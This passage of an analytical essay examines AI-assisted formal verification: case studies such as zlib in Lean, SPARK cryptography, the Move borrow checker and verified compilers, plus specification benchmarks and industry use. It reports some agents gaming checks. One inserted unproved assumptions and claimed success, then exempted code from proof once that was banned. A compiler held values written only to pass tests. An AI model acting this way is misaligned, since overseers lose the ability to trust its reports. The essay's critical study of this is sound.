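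One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 makes the sum wrap around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more into them. This is a buffer overflow, the kind of error attackers exploit, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The other bug was in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. The code used a file's listed size without checking it, so a file that listed several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

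Both bugs were outside the proof, one in its trusted base and one in unverified code. No bugs were found in the rest of the library, which is good news for users, but the round-trip theorem is probably only part of the reason, because Lean's type system already prevents many of the memory errors that are possible in C.

De Moura does not say how much working time the conversion took or what it cost. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives rough figures for a smaller project, a hobby decompressor written in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Several language models could each prove four properties of the function that builds one of the decompressor's decoding tables, for example that every step leads to a valid table entry. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models first had to rewrite the function because its original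 style was hard to reason about in Lean. The decompressor is ten times slower than the standard tool. The author also tried to prove that fast assembly code matches Lean functions, but neither he nor the models could get beyond tiny examples.

### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger collection of software, about 76,000 lines of Ada and SPARK, the subset of Ada that can be formally analysed. Coding agents wrote the code under the supervision of Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet. The collection includes ciphers, encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, and implementations of protocols such as TLS and SSH, which secure connections between computers. The agents first ran on GPT-5.5, and Philipp later switched them to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money.

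The agent wrote the tests, the specification and the code, then ran GNATprove, SPARK's automated verifier. When GNATprove could not prove something, the agent had to work out whether the cause was a bug, a missing condition, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver. The agent wrote proofs in Isabelle for a few obligations that the solvers could not handle. Philipp set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. After each project, the agent added what it had learned to an instruction file for the next one.

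GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, about a tenth of which belong to a hash map that a person had written. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange function, the proofs show that the code computes the right result. For all the quantum-resistant schemes and most of the protocol code, they show only that the program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a variable before it has a value, so that code could still compute the wrong result.

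Philipp says the cost of this assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. The claim rests on a single comparison, for a quantum-resistant scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors, whereas the agent needed about six hours of supervision:

240 working hours ÷ 6 hours of supervision = 40.

Counting the time spent on review and on building the instruction file cuts the factor roughly in half, to 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", but the paper's abstract presents the factor as a result for the whole collection.

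The developer's inexperience could account for some of the difference. The estimate for the Tokeneer specification allowed for a threefold gap between engineers. If an experienced developer had finished FrodoKEM in a third of the time, the factor would be about 7 to 13. The cost of computing matters much less, since FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme and the SSH prototype together cost €150 to run and took 16 hours of supervision.

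The FrodoKEM code also contained a defect that the proof could not reveal. One of its routines encodes a message by storing a few bits in each of many numbers, and how many bits depends on the security level the user has chosen. The agent's code always stored two, which is correct only for the smallest set of parameters. GNATprove accepted this because the mistake caused no run-time error. The code also produced the official test values for the smallest set, so only the test values for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

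The SSH prototype had a defect that was even harder to notice. Each side of an SSH connection calculates its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. GNATprove again accepted the code, because nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange also succeeded, since it does not use these keys. The mistake showed up when the prototype connected to OpenSSH, the standard implementation, and could not decrypt the first encrypted packet. Testing the program against a copy of itself would have missed the mistake, because both copies would have hashed the items in the same wrong order.

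In both cases the proof was valid but the specification was incomplete. In a third case, the agent could not prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, so it inserted statements that make GNATprove assume a fact without proof, and then reported success. Philipp noticed this during a review and forbade the practice in the instruction file. The agent later got much the same effect by marking many sections of code as exempt from proof.

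A rule against such exemptions is harder to enforce than the rules in Aria's harness. A harness can reject every proof that ends in "Admitted", but some SPARK code, such as the code that opens network connections, has to be exempt. Philipp therefore still relies on the instruction file and human review. For 76,000 lines, somebody has to read at least the list of exemptions, and the supervision hours should include that work.

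### The Move borrow checker

Move is a language for smart contracts, programs that manage money on a blockchain. Its borrow checker rejects programs that might use a reference to data that no longer exists. For example, it must reject a program that creates a reference to one field of a record and then overwrites the whole record, because the field may no longer exist.

*Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new checker for Move on the Sui blockchain. For each pair of references, the checker keeps a pattern that describes every sequence of fields leading from one to the other. The program may write through a reference only if no sequence of one or more fields leads from it to another reference. For example, if one reference points to a record and another points to a field inside it, the checker forbids overwriting the record through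 the first reference.

Ilya Sergey, one of the paper's authors, directed Claude in proving the design sound. The theorem rules out eight of the model's eleven run-time errors, including the use of a dead reference, in any program the checker accepts. The other three, such as division by zero, remain possible.

AI was so useful here because the proof has many cases to write and repair. Its central invariant has 35 parts, and Sergey had to show that each of 25 kinds of program step preserves all of them, which makes 875 cases. Most are routine, but changing one rule can break many of them. Claude wrote and repaired these cases and built the tests, while Sergey designed the rules and the overall structure of the proof. The result has 39,000 lines of Lean.

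Sergey (2026), in *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker*, estimates that steering Claude made up about 30% of the effort. Some of his instructions prevented a great deal of unnecessary work. He once told Claude to put a condition in a different invariant, because adding it to the one Claude had chosen would have forced changes throughout the proof. When Claude got stuck in a loop on a proof, he asked it to explain what it was trying to prove, and he had to understand the strategy himself to get it unstuck.

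Failed proofs also exposed three errors in the rules. For example, the rule for assignments had two arguments in the wrong order, which Sergey discovered when Claude could not show that the rule preserved the invariant. Otherwise, he would have had to find these errors by testing, or users might have found them later.

The 27 working days don't include much of the design work. Sergey dates the first definitions and experiments to May 2024, and he worked out the typing rules in December 2025, two months before most of the proof. His estimate of five to six months without AI is therefore for formalising a design that was already well advanced.

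The theorem is about a version of the checker written in Lean, not the code that runs on the blockchain. To check that the two agree, Sergey ran the Lean version on 156 programs from the real compiler's tests, of which it should accept 96 and reject 60. The tests are a sensible precaution, but a mistake in the production code could still escape both them and the proof.

Sergey thinks Claude did well partly because this kind of soundness proof follows a standard pattern and has many published examples. He expected less success with unconventional proofs, such as those in Iris. Claude wrote most of the xv6 proof in Iris later that year, so his expectation now looks too pessimistic. He also predicted that the difficulty would shift from writing proofs to designing invariants, and the xv6 team's experience supports this prediction.

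### Compilers with and without proofs

AI agents can already write a large compiler, though without a proof that it is correct. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 to write the 100,000-line C compiler mentioned earlier, which can compile the Linux kernel. Tests guided the work, and de Moura says the compiler contains fixed values whose only purpose is to pass them.

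The VerifiedJS project aimed to produce both a compiler and a proof that it is correct. Kiran, a research scientist at the Basis Research Institute who also fuzzed the Lean version of zlib, hosts the project's *VerifiedJS Agent Dashboard* on her website. AI agents were writing the compiler in Lean to translate JavaScript into WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers can run. The compiler works in stages, each turning the program into a simpler form. To verify it, the agents had to prove that every stage preserves the program's meaning, and then combine these theorems into one about the whole compiler.

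In March 2026 the compiler could handle simple arithmetic but rejected programs with function calls. The dashboard listed the proofs for five stages and the final combined theorem as unfinished. It also gave the proofs lower priority than missing JavaScript features, such as classes and some kinds of loop.

A to-do list cannot show why the proofs were missing or whether the agents finished them later. But adding features before starting the proofs was risky. Each feature would create new cases at several stages, and code written to pass tests may be needlessly hard to reason about. The models that worked on Zstandard had to rewrite one function for that reason, and many functions in a compiler could need the same.

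Other teams did finish. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) presents Axon, a compiler for which Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs. Rinard combines ordinary proofs about the compiler with credible compilation, in which the compiler produces a justification for each translation and a checker examines it. This can be easier than proving in advance that every possible translation is correct. He says the proofs remove any need for people to read the verified code.

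Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a verified compiler for the smart-contract language Solidity. Nobody at Paradigm read or wrote any of its code. GPT-5.6 did most of the work, with help from a specialised prover and another general model. Paradigm still calls the project "nowhere close to a fully automated effort", but suspects that agents will be able to do such work from a single instruction by the end of the year.

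Solidus has two weaknesses that its proof does not address. It produces almost three times as much code as the standard Solidity compiler, and blockchain users pay to store and run code. The agents in the Vero benchmark likewise chose slow programs that were easy to prove correct. The other weakness is the formal definition of Solidity. Paradigm had to create this definition, says it probably still has gaps, and has invited outsiders to look for them.

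### Category Labs' estimate

Category Labs develops software for the Monad blockchain, which orders transactions before running them. This saves time, but the network could accept a transaction based on a user's balance from a few blocks ago, after the user has spent the money needed for the fee. That would stop the blockchain, so Monad reserves part of each user's balance for fees.

In July 2025 the company proved in Rocq that every transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fee. The work took four person-weeks by hand, because coding agents were not yet very useful for such proofs. A year later the company wrote that it "would not be surprised" if agents could now do more than 95% of the proof and cut the time to under one person-week.

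This is an estimate, since Category Labs did not report repeating the proof with agents. It is still fairly cautious, because 5% of four person-weeks is only one working day. The other days would presumably go into directing the agents and checking the theorem.

The four person-weeks also cover only part of the job. The proof concerns a model of the rule, and it assumes seven properties of the software that runs transactions. Category Labs later wrote the C++ code, and a mistake in it crashed a node on a test network before the public launch. The company proved only afterwards that the C++ function matches the model. The other half of the rule, written in Rust, remained unverified.

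Its reports on working with agents are more useful than the estimate. Agents often take days to finish a proof, and a project may pay for days of computing on a theorem that is false. Agents often find a counterexample at once when asked for one directly. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 could not find the C++ mistake by reviewing the code, and it sketched a bogus proof when given the formal specification. It found the mistake when asked for a counterexample to the same specification. The company now has agents look for counterexamples before they attempt a proof.

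### Missing failures and guessed baselines

AI agents have now verified a compression library and a borrow checker, and one finished proof of each is enough to show that such work is possible. These reports are poor evidence of how often such projects succeed or how much they save.

The authors chose what to verify, and several picked targets well suited to verification. zlib has a clear public description and an existing set of tests. The soundness proof for Move follows a familiar pattern, and the Zstandard table is a small, self-contained problem. Companies more often need to verify software that has a vague description and years of accumulated exceptions.

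These reports also share the usual bias towards successes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* lists only successful projects in its survey of recent AI-assisted proofs, including one in which Claude produced 258 of 260 lemmas and another in which Microsoft researchers verified about 50 standard algorithms and data structures. Philipp says the agents completed every module they attempted, and he abandoned only a brief experiment with a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Signs of failure appear in less formal sources, such as the to-do list for VerifiedJS and a few lines about assembly code at the end of a hobbyist's blog post. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues are unusually direct about the limits of such evidence, calling their own report on AI-written proofs "anecdotal".

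The savings are uncertain because hardly anyone has done the same job both ways.

| Case | People's time with AI | Time without AI | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Not given | Not given | None |
| FrodoKEM | 6 hours, or about 12 with review and preparation | About 240 hours | A comparable project by one junior developer |
| Move | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months | Time without AI is an estimate |
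| Monad fee rule | Less than 1 person-week | 4 person-weeks | Time with AI is an estimate |
| lf-lean | Not given | 3 person-months and 2.5 person-years | Time without AI is an estimate |

The last row is for a project with 1,276 AI-written translations, each checked against a program-generated specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* splits the human estimate into translation and verification, which makes it easier to question, but it is still a guess.

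People who estimate how much work a proof would have taken by hand after an AI has finished it know how the proof turned out, but not how many failed attempts a human team would have made. They may also want the project to look impressive. Category Labs has a better baseline than most because it recorded the human time before capable agents existed. It could give agents the 2025 design without the old proof and record how much time its engineers spend. But the old proof is public, so the result would raise the same doubts about memorised proofs as Aria's.

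## Costs that remain: specifications, system models and upkeep

The SSH code in Philipp's collection was verified with two hash inputs in the wrong order because the specification did not state their order. A cheaper proof would not have caught this error. Somebody still has to write a specification that rules out such mistakes, formally define the programming language and hardware, and keep the proof valid when something changes.

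### A useless program that sorts correctly

The specification of this Dafny method requires only that the output be in ascending order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no item in *b* is larger than an item that comes after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items to compare, so the postcondition holds and the proof succeeds.

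As Heiser's sorting example showed, also requiring the right length would not be enough. The output must contain each item exactly as often as the input does, which takes one line to write in Dafny:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each item occurs but ignores the order. With this line added, Dafny rejects a program that always returns the empty list, and the AI has to write a real sorting program and find its invariants. A benchmark that counted only successful proofs would therefore reward a model for leaving the line out.

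Experts can miss such gaps. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It requires every item in the result to occur in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the common items. An automated check found the omission.

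### Ways to check a specification

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Researchers have several indirect ways to find faults:

- They run tests with correct outputs. A specification that rejects one of them is too strong.
- They use mutants, which are correct outputs that someone has deliberately altered. For the input 3, 1, 2, the faulty sorting specification rejects 1, 3, 2 but accepts both 1, 2 and 1, 2, 4, so it catches one mutant out of three.
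- They try to prove consequences that should follow, for instance that every item in the input also occurs in the output. They can also try to prove that the postcondition is true of every possible output, in which case it is worthless.
- They compare the specification with one they trust, by trying to prove that each implies the other.
- They ask people to read it, or to judge examples of what it allows.

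*Spec-Harness* (2026), which evaluates specifications for Java, scores preconditions and postconditions separately, so that a low score shows which part needs repair.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of writing specifications from plain descriptions. The researchers gave AI agents 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked for a precondition and postcondition in Verus. Each agent had 75 minutes, a budget of $2.50, the documentation and three sample tests. The researchers then ran each specification on an average of more than 200 tests per problem. Many came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test.

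Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are probably out of date, and the kinds of error are more informative. Some specifications left out a condition on the input, some rejected correct answers, and some accepted wrong ones, such as a rectangle that was not the best available. On nearly 19% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's specification accepted everything it should have but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. Tests with only correct examples would have missed all of these errors.

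Asking a model to review specifications helps only somewhat. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had failed a test and judged 49 of them correct.

Open-weight models also did badly with TLA+. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 of them with four prompting methods. With the best method, 8.6% of runs passed an automatic check. The other three methods scored zero because of errors such as missing modules, so some of the failures may be due more to the tools than to the models.

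A specification can also be wrong even when an AI has proved that a program meets it. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust functions, and examined 7,081 results that Verus had accepted. One function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required a list of the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would have allowed [9].

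Only 42.3% of the accepted specifications passed all three of the researchers' checks. About 1.5% failed because they excluded every input or allowed every output, and tests exposed faults in 23.6%. Most of the other failures occurred only because Verus could not prove the specification equivalent to a reference specification, which can happen even when the two are equivalent. The share with real faults is therefore probably between a quarter and a little over half. That share would presumably be lower today, because most of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were already old at the time of the study.

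The researchers also measured how good the tests were by deliberately damaging specifications they had shown to be equivalent to the reference. When they weakened the postcondition, the tests caught 334 of 415 changes. A team relying on tests of this quality would miss about one in five such errors.

The reference specifications had faults too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious ones and found likely defects in 36, about 5% of the whole benchmark. Eleven AI-written specifications had failed the comparison with one of those 36, and after the researchers repaired it, ten of the eleven turned out to be equivalent to it. A Strange Attractor cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services.

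### Specifications that copy the bug

Companies mostly need to verify code that may contain errors. If an AI works out the specification from that code, the specification may describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 903 faulty C programs written by people. Each model received the plain description and the program but was not told that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make the proof fail. The researchers sorted the results mainly by running each specification on test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human analysis of a sample.

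| Result for 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so the proof fails | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but the proof fails anyway | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Proof succeeds because the specification follows the bug | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Proof succeeds because the specification is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 176 | 413 | 390 |

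Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5's true figure may be higher, because its specifications were often too complicated for the researchers to classify. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning mode, which made the task harder.

The most dangerous results are those in which the proof of a faulty program succeeds, because the user would then believe the program was correct. They made up 3.7% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 9.2% of GPT-5.4-mini's. In most of these cases the specification matched the program's buggy behavior, which checks for trivial postconditions would not reveal.

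The same study shows why a high rate of successful proofs can be misleading. One correct program counted the cells in a diamond-shaped figure of order *n* with the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. Given the description as well, it defined the figure step by step, with each order adding a ring of 4(*n* − 1) cells to the one before. The verifier could not prove that this definition agreed with the formula. The second specification was more useful even though its proof failed, because it described the figure independently of the code.

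People can help define what a program should do without reading formal specifications. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. For example, if the task is to find the elements shared by the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the user decides whether the answer should contain one 2 or two. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it. The study was small and used short programs, but it suggests that people can supply missing requirements by answering concrete questions.

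### Are specifications still easier than proofs?

Kleppmann says that writing a specification is easier than writing a proof by hand. This is clearly true for seL4, whose abstract specification took only about 3% as much effort as the kernel-specific proof. But specifications could still become the larger part of the work if AI made proofs much easier. For seL4, the two would take equal effort if AI reduced the effort of the proof by a factor of 33. If AI reduced it by a factor of 100, the specification would take three-quarters of the combined effort.

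Writing specifications may not be any easier for AI than writing proofs. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and found that it could solve 153 of them with an ordinary Python program. Yao's agent, given ready-made specifications, wrote correct programs and proofs for 96.3% of the tasks in the Verina benchmark. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that a model that can write the proof can also be trusted to write the specification.

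De Moura's proposal to use a slow, obviously correct program as the specification would avoid some of the errors. A slow sorting program could try every ordering of the input until it finds one in ascending order. Ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, so nobody would use the program in practice. But it cannot lose or add an item, so whoever writes it does not need to remember the multiset condition.

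*Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves that a more practical sorting program gives the same results as a specification of this kind. Both outputs contain the same items in ascending order, so both must begin with the smallest item. The same argument then applies to the rest of the list, one item at a time.

Another advantage of a slow program is that people who cannot read logical formulas can run it and look at the results. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Lahiri notes that the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or 1, 3, 4 if the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once. The user can run the slow program to see which answer it returns.

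A slow program used as a specification may also reject correct results. If a company sorts its employees by salary, two people with the same salary can appear in either order. If the slow program always puts them in one order, a correct fast program that uses the other order will fail the comparison. To avoid this, the specification has to describe a set of acceptable answers, which makes it more like an ordinary postcondition.

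Many important properties have no single output to compare. The xv6 theorem is that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, whatever order the cores and devices act in. A slower kernel to compare against would not express that requirement, and people would still have to decide what counts as corruption. Kleppmann's premise is therefore most convincing for functions such as compression, sorting and parsing, where a simple version is easy to write, and much less convincing for operating systems or for old business software whose intended behaviour nobody remembers.

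### Models of languages and hardware

Verifying existing code requires a formal semantics, the part of the model that defines what every expression in the language means. Official language standards are usually written in ordinary prose, which may be ambiguous or incomplete. The C standard, for example, does not define what happens when a signed integer becomes too large. A programmer might try to detect this by testing whether *x* + 1 is less than *x*. The test appears to work on many processors, where the number wraps around and becomes negative, but a C compiler may assume that overflow never happens and delete the test. A proof that assumes wrapping arithmetic would then not apply to the compiled program.

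Code written from the start in a language designed for verification, such as Dafny, largely avoids this problem. Old code is harder, and A Strange Attractor's main example is COBOL, which banks and governments still use. Every vendor added its own extensions, and the developers of a free COBOL compiler warn that a compiler for the pure 1985 standard could not handle most existing programs. Researchers in the 1990s defined a semantics that they said covered 40% of the language. Each vendor's version needs its own semantics, so the work of defining one is spread over fewer users.

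AI could rewrite the COBOL in a language with better tools, but proving that the new program does the same thing as the old one still requires a semantics for COBOL. A team could instead compare the two programs with tests and accept that the proof covers only the new program.

Research groups have built models for the most widely used languages and processors. Leroy's team defined C and several processors' assembly languages for CompCert, and the seL4 team defined the part of C that its kernel uses. The xv6 project could start from an existing model of RISC-V processors. Such models take a lot of work to build, but later projects can reuse them with little extra effort. For less common systems, each project still has to build its own. Paradigm had to define Solidity before it could verify its compiler, and Claude wrote the model of Linux for SafeJIT.

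Claude's model shows that AI can reduce the work of writing such definitions. But that model includes unrealistic assumptions, and the xv6 models had errors, so a team still has to check such definitions against the real machine.

A Strange Attractor also says that programs that run several processes at once lack adequate tools, and that this is why the multicore version of seL4 is unverified. The xv6 proof, which covers eight cores, shows that adequate tools now exist for small kernels.

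### When proofs stop working

A proof can fail even if nobody changes the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a case from AdaCore, which develops SPARK and employs Ochem as chief product officer. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved some operations that copy data between parts of memory. The code was still correct, but the proof no longer passed with the latest version of the prover. Automated provers use rules of thumb to decide what to try first. When these rules change, most proofs get easier, but some that used to succeed run out of time.

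Ochem knew that to repair the proof he had to find the checks that failed, allow more time, and add intermediate assertions to guide the prover. He expected this to take several days and had put it off for years. In 2026 he gave the job to a coding agent, along with the code and his article about the original proof. After a short discussion of strategy and a few hints, the agent finished in about an hour, most of which it spent waiting for the prover. He then had it simplify the proof so that the time limit for each check could be reduced from 600 seconds to 120.

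The changes are public, so others can inspect them. But this is one success, reported by a company that sells the tools, and the figure of several days is Ochem's own estimate. The conditions were also nearly ideal. The specification was unchanged, and the code was known to be correct and already contained most of the reasoning behind the proof.

A controlled study would start with a large set of proofs that a new prover version had broken. Specialists would repair a random half by hand and the other half with an agent, and the researchers would record the time and computing used and which repairs failed. They would also have to check that no repair had weakened a specification or added an unproved assumption.

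Repairs after a code change are riskier, because the proof may be failing due to a real bug. With xv6, agents dealt with most changes in well under an hour, but those changes were largely mechanical. If a change introduces a bug, the agent should report it instead of adjusting the specification until the proof succeeds. In the experiment with faulty C programs, Wang, Chen and colleagues let the models revise their specifications up to three times after seeing the verifier's response. GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications rose after the first revision and then fell. A company that lets agents maintain its proofs should therefore have a person approve every change to a specification, which takes time even if the proofs are cheap.

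### FM-Agent: reasoning without a proof checker

FM-Agent avoids much of this work by giving up formal proof. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, describe it as a way to apply Hoare logic, the step-by-step method behind the division proof, to large systems. The specifications are in ordinary English, and a language model judges each step.

1. FM-Agent starts with the functions at the top of the system and works down. It derives each function's specification mainly from what the functions that call it expect, so that a bug in the function is less likely to end up in the specification.
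2. The language model goes through the function block by block and describes what must be true after each one.
3. If the final description does not satisfy the specification, FM-Agent records a possible bug.
4. It then tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers the bug in the complete system, and reports only the bugs that it can trigger.

One of the bugs was in the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote. A function that recognises C's keywords saved time by rejecting any word that did not begin with one of 16 letters. This excluded `nullptr`, a keyword in the newest version of C. When Claude wrote a specification from the function alone, it copied the mistake. FM-Agent's specification, based on the function's callers, required the function to recognise all keywords, and a four-line test program confirmed the bug.

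Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on this compiler, a machine-learning system, an operating-system kernel and a database engine, all written by AI and totaling 277,000 lines of code. FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in about two days, using 3.4 billion tokens. It found 339 in the compiler, compared with 57 for a simpler version that derived specifications from the code and skipped the step-by-step reasoning.

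These results are valuable because a test confirmed each bug. However, no proof checker verifies FM-Agent's conclusions. FM-Agent can call a solver when conditions are precise enough, but a language model still has to translate them into formulas. Ding and colleagues say that the method cannot ensure soundness, which means that FM-Agent may miss bugs in the functions it checks.

A machine-checked proof would rule out every bug that the specification forbids, provided the trusted base is correct. If FM-Agent reports nothing, the language model either found no problem or found a possible one that it could not trigger. In a preliminary experiment, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of short functions in 438 of 444 cases. At that error rate, it would misjudge about 115 of the 8,549 functions in the four systems, and nobody would know which ones. The real number could be much higher or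 lower, because judging a function for all inputs is a different task from predicting one output.

For upkeep, FM-Agent also updates the specifications that a code change might affect and re-examines only the functions that changed, those with a new specification and those that call them. Ding and colleagues did not test how well this works. FM-Agent handles only sequential code, which excludes the kind of reasoning that Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed for xv6.

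## Use of AI-assisted verification in industry

A company that verifies its products has to pay for specifications, models and upkeep as well as proofs. If the total cost has fallen far enough, more companies should be proving the code they ship and keeping the proofs valid across releases. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have described work of this kind, although much of Amazon's dates from before AI agents could write long proofs.

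### Microsoft's SymCrypt

SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows, Azure Linux and Xbox. In June 2025, when the library was mostly written in C, Microsoft announced that it would write new algorithms in Rust and verify them. In July 2026 Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* presented complete proofs for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers, and for the hash function SHA-3. Both are in Windows Insider builds, the preview versions that volunteers try before general release. Microsoft plans to do the same for AES-GCM, FrodoKEM and ML-DSA. It does not say how many lines of code the proofs cover, but the two algorithms are a small part of the library.

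The work has four steps:

1. Engineers, with help from AI agents, translate the public standard into Lean. They keep its loops and array updates in the same order, so that reviewers can compare the two texts line by line, and they run the result on official test values.
2. Aeneas, the tool that also prepared the programs for the AEGIS benchmark, translates the Rust code into Lean exactly as the programmers wrote it.
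3. Agents help write a proof that the two Lean versions agree, and later help repair it when the code changes.
4. Engineers read the theorem on a web page that lists its preconditions and remaining assumptions, without having to open Lean.

One function in ML-KEM, for example, transforms 256 numbers in place. Its Lean translation takes the old array and returns a new one. The theorem states that if the old array represents a valid polynomial, the new one represents the result the standard prescribes. The theorem covers the portable version and the fast versions for Intel-type and Arm processors. Some processor instructions have only a short, human-reviewed Lean description, so these descriptions are part of the trusted base. The theorem also doesn't rule out timing leaks, which Microsoft plans to look for separately in the compiled code.

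Son Ho, who works on the project, is quoted on Lean's June 2026 slides as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." If so, proof is no longer the team's bottleneck. But fast cryptographic code is slow to write, and the team can take its specification from the standard. Microsoft also says that agents can dramatically speed up work that used to take specialists months, but it doesn't report the hours spent. The first proofs were published thirteen months after the announcement, and some of the team's effort went into automation that can be reused for later algorithms.

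### Amazon's Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what, such as a rule that users may edit their own documents unless the documents are in the trash. According to the paper *Cedar*, the commercial services Amazon Verified Permissions and AWS Verified Access use the language.

The team proves theorems about a short model of Cedar written in Lean, not about the code that runs in those services. One theorem is that a request is always denied if any rule forbids it. Programmers write the production code separately in Rust, and a program gives both versions the same random inputs and compares their answers. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* (April 2024) reports 1,673 lines for the model, 5,714 for the proofs and 24,915 for the Rust code, including many tests. The longest proof took 18 person-days. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk by Varun Pant,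 reports about 100 million comparisons a night. Amazon releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and comparisons are up to date.

The comparisons could still miss a bug in the Rust code, but they have found many. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, counted 25 bugs that the team had found by comparing the two versions and 4 through failed proofs. At that stage, the team had found most of the bugs by testing against a precise model, which a company could do without proving anything.

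A newer service analyses Cedar rules, for example to check whether two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes a verified Lean version, which Amazon's developers ported to Rust for production and now use to test the Rust version every day. Torlak's time logs show 505 hours of work on the proofs. They cover about 1,700 lines of the model (another 566 lines, which deal with the solver, are trusted):

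505 hours ÷ 8 hours a day ÷ 1,700 lines ≈ 0.037 person-days per line.

That figure is between a seventh and an eighth of seL4's 0.28 and close to the 0.031 for xv6. Torlak credits dividing the proof into reusable lemmas. An earlier attempt in Dafny had produced some 8,000 lines that were fragile and hard to maintain. A clean model without pointers or concurrency is also far easier to verify than a kernel in C, so low effort per line is not in itself a sign that AI did the work. The lemmas made later work quick too. Five analyses took one working day to model and prove, and three additions to the Cedar language took eight days, four days and a few minutes.

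Amazon also makes heavy use of verified software other than Cedar. AWS (2024) describes a separate authorization engine, specified and proved in Dafny, that handles a billion requests per second. That figure shows how much Amazon depends on the proof, but not how large the program is. SampCert, which adds carefully calculated random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and runs in the data-sharing service AWS Clean Rooms. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* mentions a newer service that keeps AI agents within limits, which customers write in a language covered by Lean proofs.

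The broadest effort is to verify the Rust standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports on a public campaign that paid contributors to solve verification problems. Contributors verified 989 functions against formal contracts, which are preconditions and postconditions like those of the division program. A tool also generated 16,748 small set-ups for checking functions automatically, and 11,970 of them (71%) passed. These automatic checks detect only certain kinds of undefined behaviour, such as invalid memory access, so the two counts can't be added together.

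### Google's zerocopy

Google's zerocopy library lets Rust programs treat raw bytes as structured data without copying them. This requires "unsafe" Rust, code whose memory safety the compiler cannot guarantee. According to Lean's slides, such code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, and programmers usually justify its safety only in ordinary comments.

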